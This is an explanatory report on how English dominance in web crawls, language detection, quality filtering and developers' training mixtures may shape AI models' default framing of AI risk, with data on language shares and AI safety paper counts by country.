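# English Dominance and Non-English AI Safety Writing in AI Training Data

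## How web text becomes a model's default view of AI risk

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. The largest share is in English. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive of web pages is a source for many of these collections, describes English content as over-represented. Some of the text is AI safety writing, meaning papers, reports, essays, news and forum posts about preventing any kind of harm from AI systems. Non-English writing of this kind may be scarce in the collections. If so, a chatbot's answer to a question about the dangers of AI may present the concerns of one English-speaking community as everyone's.

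### From web page to assistant

A Swahili essay about the working conditions of data labellers, the people who tag the images and text on which AI systems train, might appear on a small Kenyan website. A crawler has to find it before it can influence a model. Common Crawl's crawler follows links and saves copies of what it reaches, and its September 2026 archive alone holds 2.17 billion pages. Site owners can block the crawler, and it can't reach much of social media. It also cuts off long files, at 1 mebibyte per page until March 2025 and at 5 mebibytes now. Detection software then labels the language. According to Common Crawl's *August Crawl Archive Introduces Language Annotations* (2018), the detector recognises 160 languages and can identify up to three on a page.

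The archive needs a lot of processing before it becomes a pretraining corpus, the text from which a model first learns. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes this processing for a public corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. The software drops addresses on a blocklist of adult sites and extracts the plain text from each remaining page. A classifier sends every page scoring 0.65 or higher for English to a separate English corpus. All other pages, including the Swahili essay, go to a second classifier with labels for 1,880 languages. A page in a language without a label is either discarded or labeled as another language.

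The classifier also gives each label a confidence score, and pages below a cut-off drop out. Penedo and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each language:

cut-off = max{0.3, min{0.9, Med(X) − σ(X)}}

Here X is the distribution of confidence scores for the language, Med(X) is its median and σ(X) is its standard deviation. The cut-off is one standard deviation below the median, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. For Swahili, a cut-off of about 0.3 worked best in their tests, and even that discards almost 65% of the data labelled as Swahili. Much of this data can be noise or pages in a related language, but the essay must still score above the cut-off to be kept.

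The next step is deduplication. The software compares overlapping runs of five words, groups nearly identical documents, keeps one from each group and records the group's size. Filters then remove pages that appear to be low-quality. For example, a page must contain at least two of its language's most common words, and one family of rules sets each threshold at the level that would discard 10% of that language's Wikipedia text. Some pipelines add a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages so that developers can drop those with low scores. Developers disagree about whether to use one. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that the designers of one well-known pipeline preferred hand-written rules to machine-learned filters because they wanted less bias and more transparency.

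Upsampling means showing a model some kinds of text more often than they occur in the source data. Penedo and colleagues use the size of each duplicate group to decide how many times each surviving page appears. Pages from groups of the size that their filters rejected least appear ten times. Pages from group sizes with an above-average rejection rate appear once, and in most of the languages they checked, this included pages with no duplicates. An essay that nobody reposted would therefore normally appear once, while one that a moderate number of sites had copied could appear several times. The model's developer then chooses how much of each language to put into the final mixture.

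During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each document changes the model's internal numbers very slightly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes how these small changes might matter much later, because models can absorb statements from training text and apply them in quite different settings. Researchers call this out-of-context learning. The paper's experimental models were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens with longer and better documents.

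After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, and assistant training turns it into a chatbot. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million example conversations for this, followed by 270,000 pairs of answers that taught the model which of two replies to prefer. Developers' own opinions can enter the model at this stage without passing through the web. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, reports that developers share a definition of alignment as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and that they disclose little about how they choose the people who rate answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a long statement of the values it wants the model to have. It uses this "constitution" directly in training, to produce synthetic text and to rank responses, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).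 A chatbot's tendency towards one view of AI risk may therefore come from the pretraining corpus, from assistant training, or from both.

### One question, three framings

*Framing*, by the political scientist Robert Entman (1993), gives the standard account of such a lean. It says that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A frame typically includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a given text may include only some of these. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American news coverage, which identified foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels and endorsed US support for the other side. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because audiences seldom think of the missing alternative themselves.

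A framing of AI risk is a choice of which harms count, what causes them, who is responsible and what would help. For example, someone who asks a model what the most serious danger from AI is and what to do about it might get an answer about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. That answer could draw on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which traces most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI to models with harmful values, or with too little knowledge or wisdom. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, the document instructs Claude to put safety first, meaning that it should leave humans able to oversee AI.

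In Foxglove's *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024), 97 data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi described watching murders and child abuse for more than eight hours a day, many of them for less than $2 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* reports that software also monitors moderators and scores their work. According to one worker, a poor score can cost them pay even when the material was hard to judge.

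Chinese officials approach AI risk from another starting point. In September 2025, two bodies under the country's internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that pairs risks with countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. In a commentary that China Daily reported, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described the framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

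| | Loss of control | Labour and surveillance | Information security and social stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI acts in ways that people cannot correct or stop | Companies underpay, traumatise and monitor the people behind AI | AI spreads forbidden or false content and unsettles work and society |
| Cause | Flaws in a model's values or knowledge | Outsourcing by US firms that disregard Kenyan courts | Misuse, technical defects and the rapid spread of open models |
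| Judgement | A danger to everyone, even if nobody intends it | Exploitation | A threat to public order and the state |
| Remedy | Better training and human oversight | Unions, enforceable labour law, liability in US courts | Technical standards, content labels, risk grading |

Real documents do not fit the columns neatly. Framework 2.0 also warns of falling demand for labour and proposes circuit breakers for when an AI system escapes control. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) discusses facial recognition by the Ugandan police and the loss of entry-level jobs, but groups them under the *International AI Safety Report*'s headings of malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. A text's framing shows more in its priorities and recommendations than in which harms it mentions.

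Most complaints about English dominance concern the Bay Area framing, in which the central risk is losing control of highly capable AI. A main remedy is technical alignment, the work of making a system's behaviour match human intentions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticises this kind of AI safety research as a narrow agenda that studies models and neglects the people and institutions around them. An English-language commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, treats talk of existential risk from frontier models as a strategic move, because it presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

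The view is common in the labs and online forums of the San Francisco Bay Area, but people hold it elsewhere too. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a People's Daily commentator published by China Daily, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences urged putting safety first in developing superintelligence. Even if the view began in one small community, it could still be correct.

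### Three claims inside one worry

A model's default framing is the one it uses when a question does not ask for a particular framing. The worry that English dominance produces a Bay Area default combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The scarcity claim is that pretraining corpora contain little non-English safety writing. This could be true because few people write such texts, or because many do and the data pipeline loses them, and each cause needs a different remedy.

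Scarcity alone does not establish the influence claim, which holds that it changes what models say. Entman cautioned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee any influence on its audience, and the link between a corpus and a chatbot's answer is at least as indirect, because assistant training comes between them. A few clear documents might be enough for a model to describe a framing accurately but too few for it to offer that framing unprompted.

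The universality claim is that the model presents one framing as if everyone held it. A chatbot that names loss of control as the main risk has a default, but it is not treating that default as universal if it adds that labour organisers in Nairobi or regulators in Beijing would start with other risks. The default may also change with the language of the prompt, so that the same model stresses one set of harms in English and another in Chinese. This would count against a single exported view, although a user who only asks in one language could not notice it.

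Any of the three claims can be true while another is false. For example, a company could train a chatbot to take a Bay Area view of AI risk by default, even if the chatbot's corpus was perfectly balanced. Evidence for the universality claim is therefore weak evidence about scarcity.

A model's default view of AI risk matters more as AI systems begin to do safety research. A chatbot's framing affects one reply, which the reader can dispute. In a research system, the same default could determine which harms the system studies and what it measures before any person looks at the results. If those results are published online, they can enter the next training corpus.

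### Language is not viewpoint

Most available counts sort text by language because software can detect it easily. Nobody has a comparable detector for viewpoint, and language is a poor substitute. The Nairobi workers wrote their letter to President Biden in English. Segun and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, also wrote their paper in English, so a count by language groups it with an essay from San Francisco.

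Chinese-language text can also carry an American framing of AI risk. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the risks of powerful AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) recounts that a popular account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, carried a faithful summary the next day, and that a Chinese financial outlet ran a nearly complete translation. The translation left out a politically important paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A language detector would label both texts Chinese, although their framing is largely Californian.

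Translation can also cause one document to be counted as both English and non-English writing. Framework 2.0 came out in Chinese with an official English version, and deduplication of the kind that Penedo and colleagues describe works within each language, so both copies could survive. The Chinese word *anquan* also makes safety writing harder to identify because it means both safety and security. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained, a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may concern extreme risks, cybersecurity or political content, which a keyword search cannot distinguish.

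A country or region does not have a single viewpoint. *Astra* (2026), an English-language classification of AI risks in India's digital public services, excludes existential risks as speculative under current Indian conditions. It also excludes economy-wide job losses and most of what it calls digital colonialism, the concentration of data and computing power in a few foreign jurisdictions. Segun and colleagues, by contrast, put labour disruption and dependence on foreign technology near the centre of Africa's risks. Multilingual corpora also tend to blur regional variants of a single language, which *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) gives as a reason for a separate corpus of European Portuguese.

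### What each kind of evidence can establish

Counting pages or papers by language or country can help test the scarcity claim. Where a corpus is public, researchers can also count how many of them it includes. The leading commercial developers do not publish their training corpora, so counts from an open corpus support only an inference about those developers' models. Counting also treats a passing mention the same as a sustained argument, a weakness of content analysis that Entman criticized.

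Close reading finds framings that counting misses. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026), for example, coded articles and studies by Entman's four framing functions, using explicit rules. It coded a text as "harmful" only if the text discussed harms and no benefits, and put texts that discussed both under a separate heading. This method can establish which framings a set of texts contains and which remedies they leave out, but it is slow, depends on the readers' judgement, and gives no information about any model.

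The most direct evidence for the influence claim comes from controlled experiments on training data. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI, so that they could trace differences in behaviour to that material. They studied the "alignment prior", the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when told to play a given persona. Because this is a tendency to act, further argument is needed to apply the results to a model's default framing, which is a tendency to describe AI risk in a certain way. Cost also limits the evidence, because experimenters can rarely afford to train models as large as the ones people use.

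In an audit, researchers put the same questions to deployed models, often in several languages, and compare the answers. An audit can test the universality claim directly and reveal a default that depends on language, but by itself it cannot identify the cause, because the corpus and assistant training both shape every answer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in a related field by combining a cross-national audit with five linked studies of how government control of the media influences models through training data.

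Researchers can test whether a remedy, such as adding texts in other languages or altering assistant training, broadens what a model says. A successful trial gives developers a remedy they can use, but it does not show what narrowed the model's answers in the first place. For example, extra Swahili documents might widen a model's answers even if assistant training had narrowed them.

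## Language shares in web crawls and training mixtures

Estimates of how much of the web is in English range from about 20% to about 50%. W3Techs, a company that surveys the technologies and languages websites use, puts English at 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026 in *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that English was the main language of 50.5% of the million sites that Chrome users visit most. OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, estimates in *English@Web* that only about 20% of web pages are in English. A corpus that sampled the web evenly would have the same mix of languages as the web, so the web's true English share is the baseline for judging how much English the crawlers and training pipelines add.

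### Counting websites instead of pages

Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of counting. OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* uses an imaginary web of five sites and 62 pages to illustrate the problem.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pages | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Spanish pages | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| French pages | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
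| Language recorded if each site gets only one | English | English | English | French | Spanish | |

English accounts for 25 of the 62 pages, or 40.3%. A survey that assigns each site a single language, and uses English whenever a site has an English version, counts three of the five sites as English, or 60%. It leaves out the French pages on sites 2 and 3 and the Spanish pages on site 3. Spanish falls from 32.3% to 20%, and French from 27.4% to 20%.

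OBDILCI argues that W3Techs counts each website under only one language. This fits W3Techs' August 2026 list, where the shares add up to just under 100%. They would probably add up to much more if a site in three languages counted once for each.

OBDILCI proposes a correction:

corrected English share = W3Techs' English share ÷ rate of multilingualism

The rate of multilingualism is the number of language versions divided by the number of sites. The five sites have eight language versions, so the rate is 1.6, and 60% ÷ 1.6 = 37.5%. This is close to the true 40.3%, but it is the share of language versions that are English (three of eight), so site 4's two French pages count as much as site 1's ten English ones. The correction works only for English, because W3Techs' figure for any other language leaves out sites that also have an English version.

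For the real web, the corrected share depends heavily on the rate used. OBDILCI's worked example uses a rate of about 2 for the popular sites that W3Techs samples, which turns 50% into 25%. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) now gives a rate of 3 for the million most visited sites and 1.6 for the whole web. Dividing W3Techs' 49.5% by those rates gives 16.5% and about 31%. The correction shows convincingly that 49.5% is too high as a share of pages, but it doesn't establish by how much.

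OBDILCI's own figure of about 20% comes from an indirect model rather than a page count. The observatory has found since 1998 that the ratio of a language's share of web content to its share of internet users is usually between 0.5 and 2. Using W3Techs' numbers, the ratio is 0.08 for Chinese and 0.02 for Hindi, which OBDILCI calls implausible. It also points out that English speakers fell from 27.3% of internet users in 2011 to 15.8% in 2024, while W3Techs' English share barely moved. For both to be true, the ratio for English would have to have risen by about 73%.

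That might have happened. Companies, universities and governments publish in English for foreign readers, and many people write publicly in a language other than the one they speak at home. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but accounts for only 0.01% of Common Crawl's pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, attributes this to the Philippine internet being largely in English. Chinese speakers do much of their writing inside apps such as WeChat, where an ordinary web count would miss it. The rule that content follows users is also OBDILCI's own finding, so using it to reject a rival's figures is partly circular. The observatory accepts that indirect methods have biases too.

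OBDILCI also says that surveys of popular sites exaggerate English because the most visited sites use it most, but this objection has less support. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) shows English on 59.8% of the top 1,000 sites but only 47.8% of the top million, slightly below the 49.7% for all surveyed sites.

Page counts also give different shares for English. OBDILCI cites a count of 15 billion pages by Netsweeper, a web-filtering company, that puts English between 20% and 30%, while Common Crawl's page count puts it at about 41%. The surveys of websites agree on English but not on Chinese. W3Techs puts Chinese at 1.3% of sites, while *What languages does the web speak?*, a count by the web-data company Dataprovider, puts it at roughly 10%. Nobody knows the English share of the whole web to within ten percentage points, and the uncertainty about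 Chinese is proportionally far larger.

### What Common Crawl contains

For training a language model, the pages that a crawler fetched matter more than all the pages on the web. Common Crawl uses software to detect each page's main language and publishes each language's share of pages. The table combines figures from several 2026 papers that quote those statistics, with W3Techs' August figures for comparison.

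| Language | Common Crawl pages | W3Techs websites | World's speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.58% (July 2026) | 49.5% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% (undated crawl) | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| German | 5.98% (March 2026) | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.72% (March 2026) | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 4.99% (March 2026) | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| Spanish | 4.66% (March 2026) | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| French | 4.61% (March 2026) | 4.5% | 3.8% |
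| Arabic | 0.65% (July 2026) | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Hindi | 0.1% to 1% | under 0.1% | |
| Swahili | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | |

The July figures come from Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, and the March figures from Burkert and colleagues. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) supplies the Russian share and the speaker shares. The ranges for Hindi and Swahili come from *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). The July crawl held 2.14 billion pages, so English had around 870 million and Swahili at most about 2 million. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, had roughly 2,000 pages in March.

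English has by far the largest share of web pages, but German and Japanese are more over-represented relative to their numbers of speakers. Dividing each language's share of pages by its share of speakers, using the figures in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, gives 2.3 for English, 3.6 for German, 3.7 for Japanese, 0.4 for Chinese and less than 0.2 for Arabic. A German essay on AI risk therefore starts from a much better position than an Arabic one, though a simple two-way count would label both "non-English".

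These shares count pages, not tokens, so a two-line product listing counts as much as a long policy report. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also tend to cut text in less common languages into more pieces, so the same essay can have different token counts in different languages. The available checks suggest that counting pages instead of tokens introduces a modest error for the biggest languages. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports that 45.14% of records in Common Crawl's extracted text were labeled English and 5.19% Chinese. These records came to about 9 terabytes and 1 terabyte, a similar ratio.

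Common Crawl's language figures also leave out some of the documents that matter most for AI safety. The language detector runs only on HTML pages (Common Crawl, 2024). Governments and research institutes often publish their AI reports as PDFs, which are missing from the figures even when web pages summarising them are included.

Common Crawl's separate news archive has a different mix of languages. *Infini-News* (2026) indexed 1.36 billion articles from it, covering August 2016 to April 2026. About 507 million, or 37%, are in English. Arabic makes up 2.4%, more than three times its share of the general crawl, and Hindi makes up 1.5%. Journalism about AI in Arabic and Hindi may be better preserved than essays, reports or forum posts if developers use the news archive as well as the main one.

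Models tend to handle a language better when it has a larger share of web crawl data. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into other languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share. The test measured translation skill, not how accurately models describe the opinions of a language's speakers. A model could translate Swahili badly and still describe Kenyan objections to the AI industry accurately, because many of those objections are available in English.

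### How the crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl builds its archive by following links from a list of addresses called seeds, so the archive is not a random sample of the web. In the crawls described in its notices, the seeds included the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains and a random sample of 2 million pages that sites list in their own directories. The crawler followed links for at most six steps from these pages. Common Crawl also deliberately added seeds for 130 less-represented languages, at first 2 million page addresses and later 3 million. Since December 2024, the Web Languages Project has asked speakers of such languages to suggest more sites.

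The crawler can't fetch everything it finds, so it ranks addresses. Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the rest of the web through links. For a site x, the standard formula is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other sites y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site with a direct link to x adds 1, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. If 100 sites link to a think tank and another 1,000 are two steps away, these contribute 600 to its score. A labour group with links from three local blogs gets 3 from them, plus whatever comes through the sites that link to those blogs.

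The Mozilla Foundation (2024) concluded that this method makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive. It also described Common Crawl's coverage as strongly skewed towards English, which Common Crawl acknowledges.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) tested the effect of this ranking. It scored 3.01 million documents from 532,628 hosts in an early 2024 crawl, using ten classifiers that developers use to select training data. It then simulated crawlers that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Choosing hosts by centrality collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random, depending on the classifier. A perfectly informed crawler would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Ranking by centrality also roughly halved the number of top-level domains, the endings such as .ke and .br that often identify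 a country. Common Crawl therefore loses geographic variety in exchange for a small gain in quality, or no gain by some classifiers.

The same study contains indirect evidence that English hosts are more central. Among English hosts, centrality rises slightly with the score from one widely used classifier (a correlation of +0.064). Adding non-English hosts makes the correlation negative (−0.083). That classifier gives non-English hosts much higher scores, so the reversal makes sense if those hosts tend to have lower centrality. Both correlations are tiny, and centrality explains very little about any single site.

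Ostendorff found that Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known addresses on most hosts, although tens of millions of high-scoring pages remained unfetched on a small share of hosts. The crawl budget is therefore not the main obstacle for most sites the crawler already knows. The greatest risk for a small Kenyan website is probably that no seed or link leads the crawler to it. If one does, the crawler may well fetch every page.

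The way the crawler requests a page can also favour English. A browser can send a header that states which language the reader prefers, and according to one of Common Crawl's notices, its crawler "now sends again" a header requesting English. The header makes no difference on the many multilingual sites that give each language its own address, but other sites keep one address and use the header to choose which version to send. If a bilingual organisation's site works this way, its English text could be archived while its Swahili text, at the same address, never is. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often this happens.

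Site owners can also use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to skip, and Common Crawl obeys it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited sites in September 2025 and found that 9.5% barred Common Crawl's crawler completely. OpenAI's training crawler was disallowed on 10.6% of the sites and on a quarter of the top thousand.

Blocking is much more common in journalism. Among 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% barred OpenAI's crawler. The rate was 55.4% for outlets that a media-rating site scored high on factual reporting and 3.7% for those it scored low. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared releases of FineWeb, a public English corpus made from Common Crawl. Text from the high-scoring outlets fell from 0.46% of tokens in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. They did not report blocking by language, so the effect on the English share is unknown.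 Blocking could make careful reporting on AI risk disappear from the corpus faster than partisan commentary or company blogs on the subject.

Licensing deals can restore some of the lost journalism, but only for the developer that pays. Six outlets named in the paper, all American or European, let in OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Post*, *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*.

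### From the crawl to a training corpus

The English share can change far more after the crawl than during it. FineWeb and DCLM, two well-known public corpora, keep only English pages, so developers who train on these corpora alone use none of the 59% of Common Crawl that is not in English. FineWeb2, whose processing steps the previous section described, covers the other languages. A developer who wants a multilingual model must decide how to combine FineWeb2 with the English text.

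All these corpora depend on software to tell languages apart. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works on real web text. More than eighty volunteers, most of them language-technology researchers, marked up pages in languages they knew, creating a benchmark that covers 109 language varieties. The team ran eight popular detectors on it and on five older test sets, and found that the older tests overestimate accuracy for many languages. Those tests mostly use clean text, such as professional translations and Wikipedia articles, while web pages are full of menus, addresses and mixtures of languages.

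Language detectors that cover hundreds of languages often learn the rarer ones from religious texts, mainly Bible translations, because little else is available. GlotLID, the detector behind FineWeb2, tends to pick out religious text when it sorts web pages. An essay on facial recognition shares little vocabulary with scripture, so a detector could easily give it a low confidence score or the wrong label. Detectors may therefore make more errors on writing about AI than on the average page in the same language, although the CommonLID team did not test this.

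Some of the errors favour English directly. The volunteers' data contained many stray English lines, which the team removed with a separate detector. They had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because the detector mistook too many lines in those languages for English. If FineWeb2's pipeline made a similar mistake when separating out English, a Nigerian Pidgin article might still be kept, but it would count as English and go through filters designed for English.

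The benchmark may still be too lenient because it excludes pages that every existing detector missed. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used those detectors to choose which documents to show volunteers, since searching random web pages for a rare language would have taken far too long. Common Crawl's official shares have a related weakness, as Burkert and colleagues warn that they probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

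A corpus can also contain plenty of text about a region but little in that region's languages. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 by culture, language and region. Its first analysis used all of FineWeb2 but only about a fiftieth of the English documents, and found gaps in the coverage of whole regions. Adding the remaining English documents closed those gaps. In the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, the main local languages other than English provided at most 5% of the documents about each region. In Central America and Central Asia, local languages provided most of the documents.

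A model trained on this material would learn about Middle Africa mainly through English. Readers can't tell from the labels whether a writer was a journalist in Kinshasa or a consultant in London. A developer who removed English text to balance the corpus would also remove most of its text about the region.

### Quality classifiers and language

Many pipelines then apply a quality classifier, which predicts how useful a text will be for training. Developers usually judge usefulness by how well the finished model does on standard tests. Several of the most popular classifiers were trained only on English examples.

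FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational value. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, a large language model rated half a million text samples on a scale from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learned to imitate the ratings. The corpus keeps text that scores at least 3. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's samples of FineWeb releases since 2022, only 9.7% of tokens met that threshold.

A filter like this can narrow the range of viewpoints within English. The Nairobi workers' open letter to President Biden would pass any language filter, but it would probably score lower than a tutorial on technical alignment, because it is testimony and a list of demands and does not read like a lesson. No published comparison of AI safety texts confirms this.

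The effect on other languages is less predictable. Ostendorff compared the median scores that English-trained classifiers gave to English and non-English hosts, and found that the higher-scoring group depended on the classifier. The DCLM classifier gave non-English hosts a median of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. A classifier from Nemotron-CC, an English corpus by the chip company NVIDIA, gave English hosts a median of 0.49 and non-English hosts 0.37. Scores are not comparable across the two classifiers, but the gap between languages is clear within each.

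The DCLM classifier learned to separate good English text from ordinary English text, so its high score for a Swahili page may reflect little more than the unfamiliar words and does not show that it favours foreign writing. These scores do not keep non-English pages in the DCLM dataset, because the pipeline removes those pages before it applies the classifier. However, if a developer ran the classifier on a mixed-language crawl with a single cut-off, non-English pages could crowd out English ones regardless of merit. With the Nemotron classifier, English pages could crowd out non-English ones.

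Classifiers trained on several languages avoid this problem. Ostendorff tested JQL-Edu, which covers more than 35 languages, and a classifier built for FineWeb2. Both tended to give higher scores to non-English hosts with higher centrality, with correlations of +0.137 and +0.186. Such a filter treats languages more fairly, but it may still score a national newspaper or a university higher than a small campaign group. JQL-Edu also covers only a small part of the more than 1,000 languages in FineWeb2.

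### What developers disclose about their mixtures

English is more dominant in the datasets developers can download than in Common Crawl. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* measured the datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and data. English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the volume, and multilingual datasets that include English made up another 29.8%. Chinese-only datasets made up 1.0% and Russian-only datasets 0.5%, although each language accounts for more than 5% of Common Crawl's pages. Some Chinese and Russian text is in the multilingual datasets, so the real drop is smaller than the gap between these figures.

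Downloads lean even further towards English, but less than they used to. English-only datasets account for 79.4% of all downloads since the site began and 67.6% of those in November 2025. The corresponding shares for multilingual datasets that include English are 11.8% and 20.1%.

Developers choose the final training mixture, but few describe it precisely. Common Crawl reports that filtered versions of its archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 put English at 93% of the words in the training data. Meta's papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3, NVIDIA's on Nemotron-4, and the technical report on Apertus, an open model from Swiss public institutions, give at least partial figures. The Allen Institute for AI built OLMo 3 as an English model and publishes the model's training data. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 gives the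 number of languages but not their shares.

| Model | Year | English share | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 93% of words | 7% other languages |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 89.7% | German 0.17%, Chinese 0.13%; 8.4% unidentified, partly code |
| Nemotron-4 | 2024 | 70% | 15% other languages, 15% code |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Not stated | 8% of tokens multilingual; the rest includes mathematics and code |
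| Apertus | 2025 | About 60% at most | About 40% non-English, from more than 1,800 languages |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Not stated | 119 languages and dialects |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | Nearly all natural-language text | Open training data |

The figures use different units and treat code differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But Chinese accounts for about 5% of the pages in Common Crawl and only 0.13% of Llama 2's training data, a gap too large for the difference between counting pages and counting tokens to plausibly explain. Meta's selection removed most of the Chinese text in the crawl. Apertus used the same general kind of web data and ended up with around 40% non-English text. The share of English in a model's training data depends at least as much on what its developer wants the model to do as on which languages are on the web. The later section on remedies covers experiments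 on which mixtures work best.

None of these shares measures AI safety writing. If safety texts followed the general pattern, Llama 2's training data would have contained hundreds of English ones for each Chinese one. The ratio may differ, because a subject can be more common in one language than in another, and because filters treat reports, news and forum posts differently.

The table omits the most widely used models because their developers keep the training corpora private. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, does not describe how the company built the dataset. Today's commercial chatbots work in many languages, which suggests that their training data contains more non-English text than Llama 2's did, but a model can also learn a language from a small share of a very large corpus.

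## Counts of AI safety papers and documents by country and language

Language shares describe a whole corpus, so they don't show how much AI safety writing it holds. The fullest public count of such writing covers research articles and sorts them by where their authors work. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation, and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. It counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so the figures don't measure how much people write on AI safety in Chinese, German or Hindi.

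### Articles by country

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of all safety articles | Citations per article | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 48.1 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 35.5 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 32.3 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 37.8 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 13.0 | 2% |

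An article counts once for each country where any of its authors works, so a paper by a team in Beijing and London adds one to the rows for China and the United Kingdom. The last column covers the most-cited 10% of articles from each year. About 13.5% of articles with authors in China are in this group, almost the same as the 13.9% for the United States. India's citation average is low partly because many of its articles are recent, as its output grew nearly sixteenfold. But only 4.3% of Indian articles are in the most-cited group, even though it compares articles only with others from the same year. The ideas in a highly cited article probably appear more often in web text, because blog posts, course notes and later papers repeat them.

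The two big Bay Area universities wrote a small part of this literature. Stanford had 445 articles and Berkeley had 412, together at most about 7% of the US total. Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, had 646, and Tsinghua, in Beijing, had 588. Tsinghua also had more of the most-cited articles than any other organisation. If a Bay Area framing dominates the training data, it more likely came mainly from the region's essays, forum posts and company blogs than from academic papers. The Observatory doesn't count those sources because its database covers journal articles, conference papers, preprints and similar works.

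The rule about English titles and abstracts includes papers written in Chinese if they have an English abstract, but excludes those with neither an English title nor an English abstract. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, 30% of the articles in its database have a title in a language other than English. The Observatory has also lost access to many journals published in China, so some Chinese papers never reach the database.

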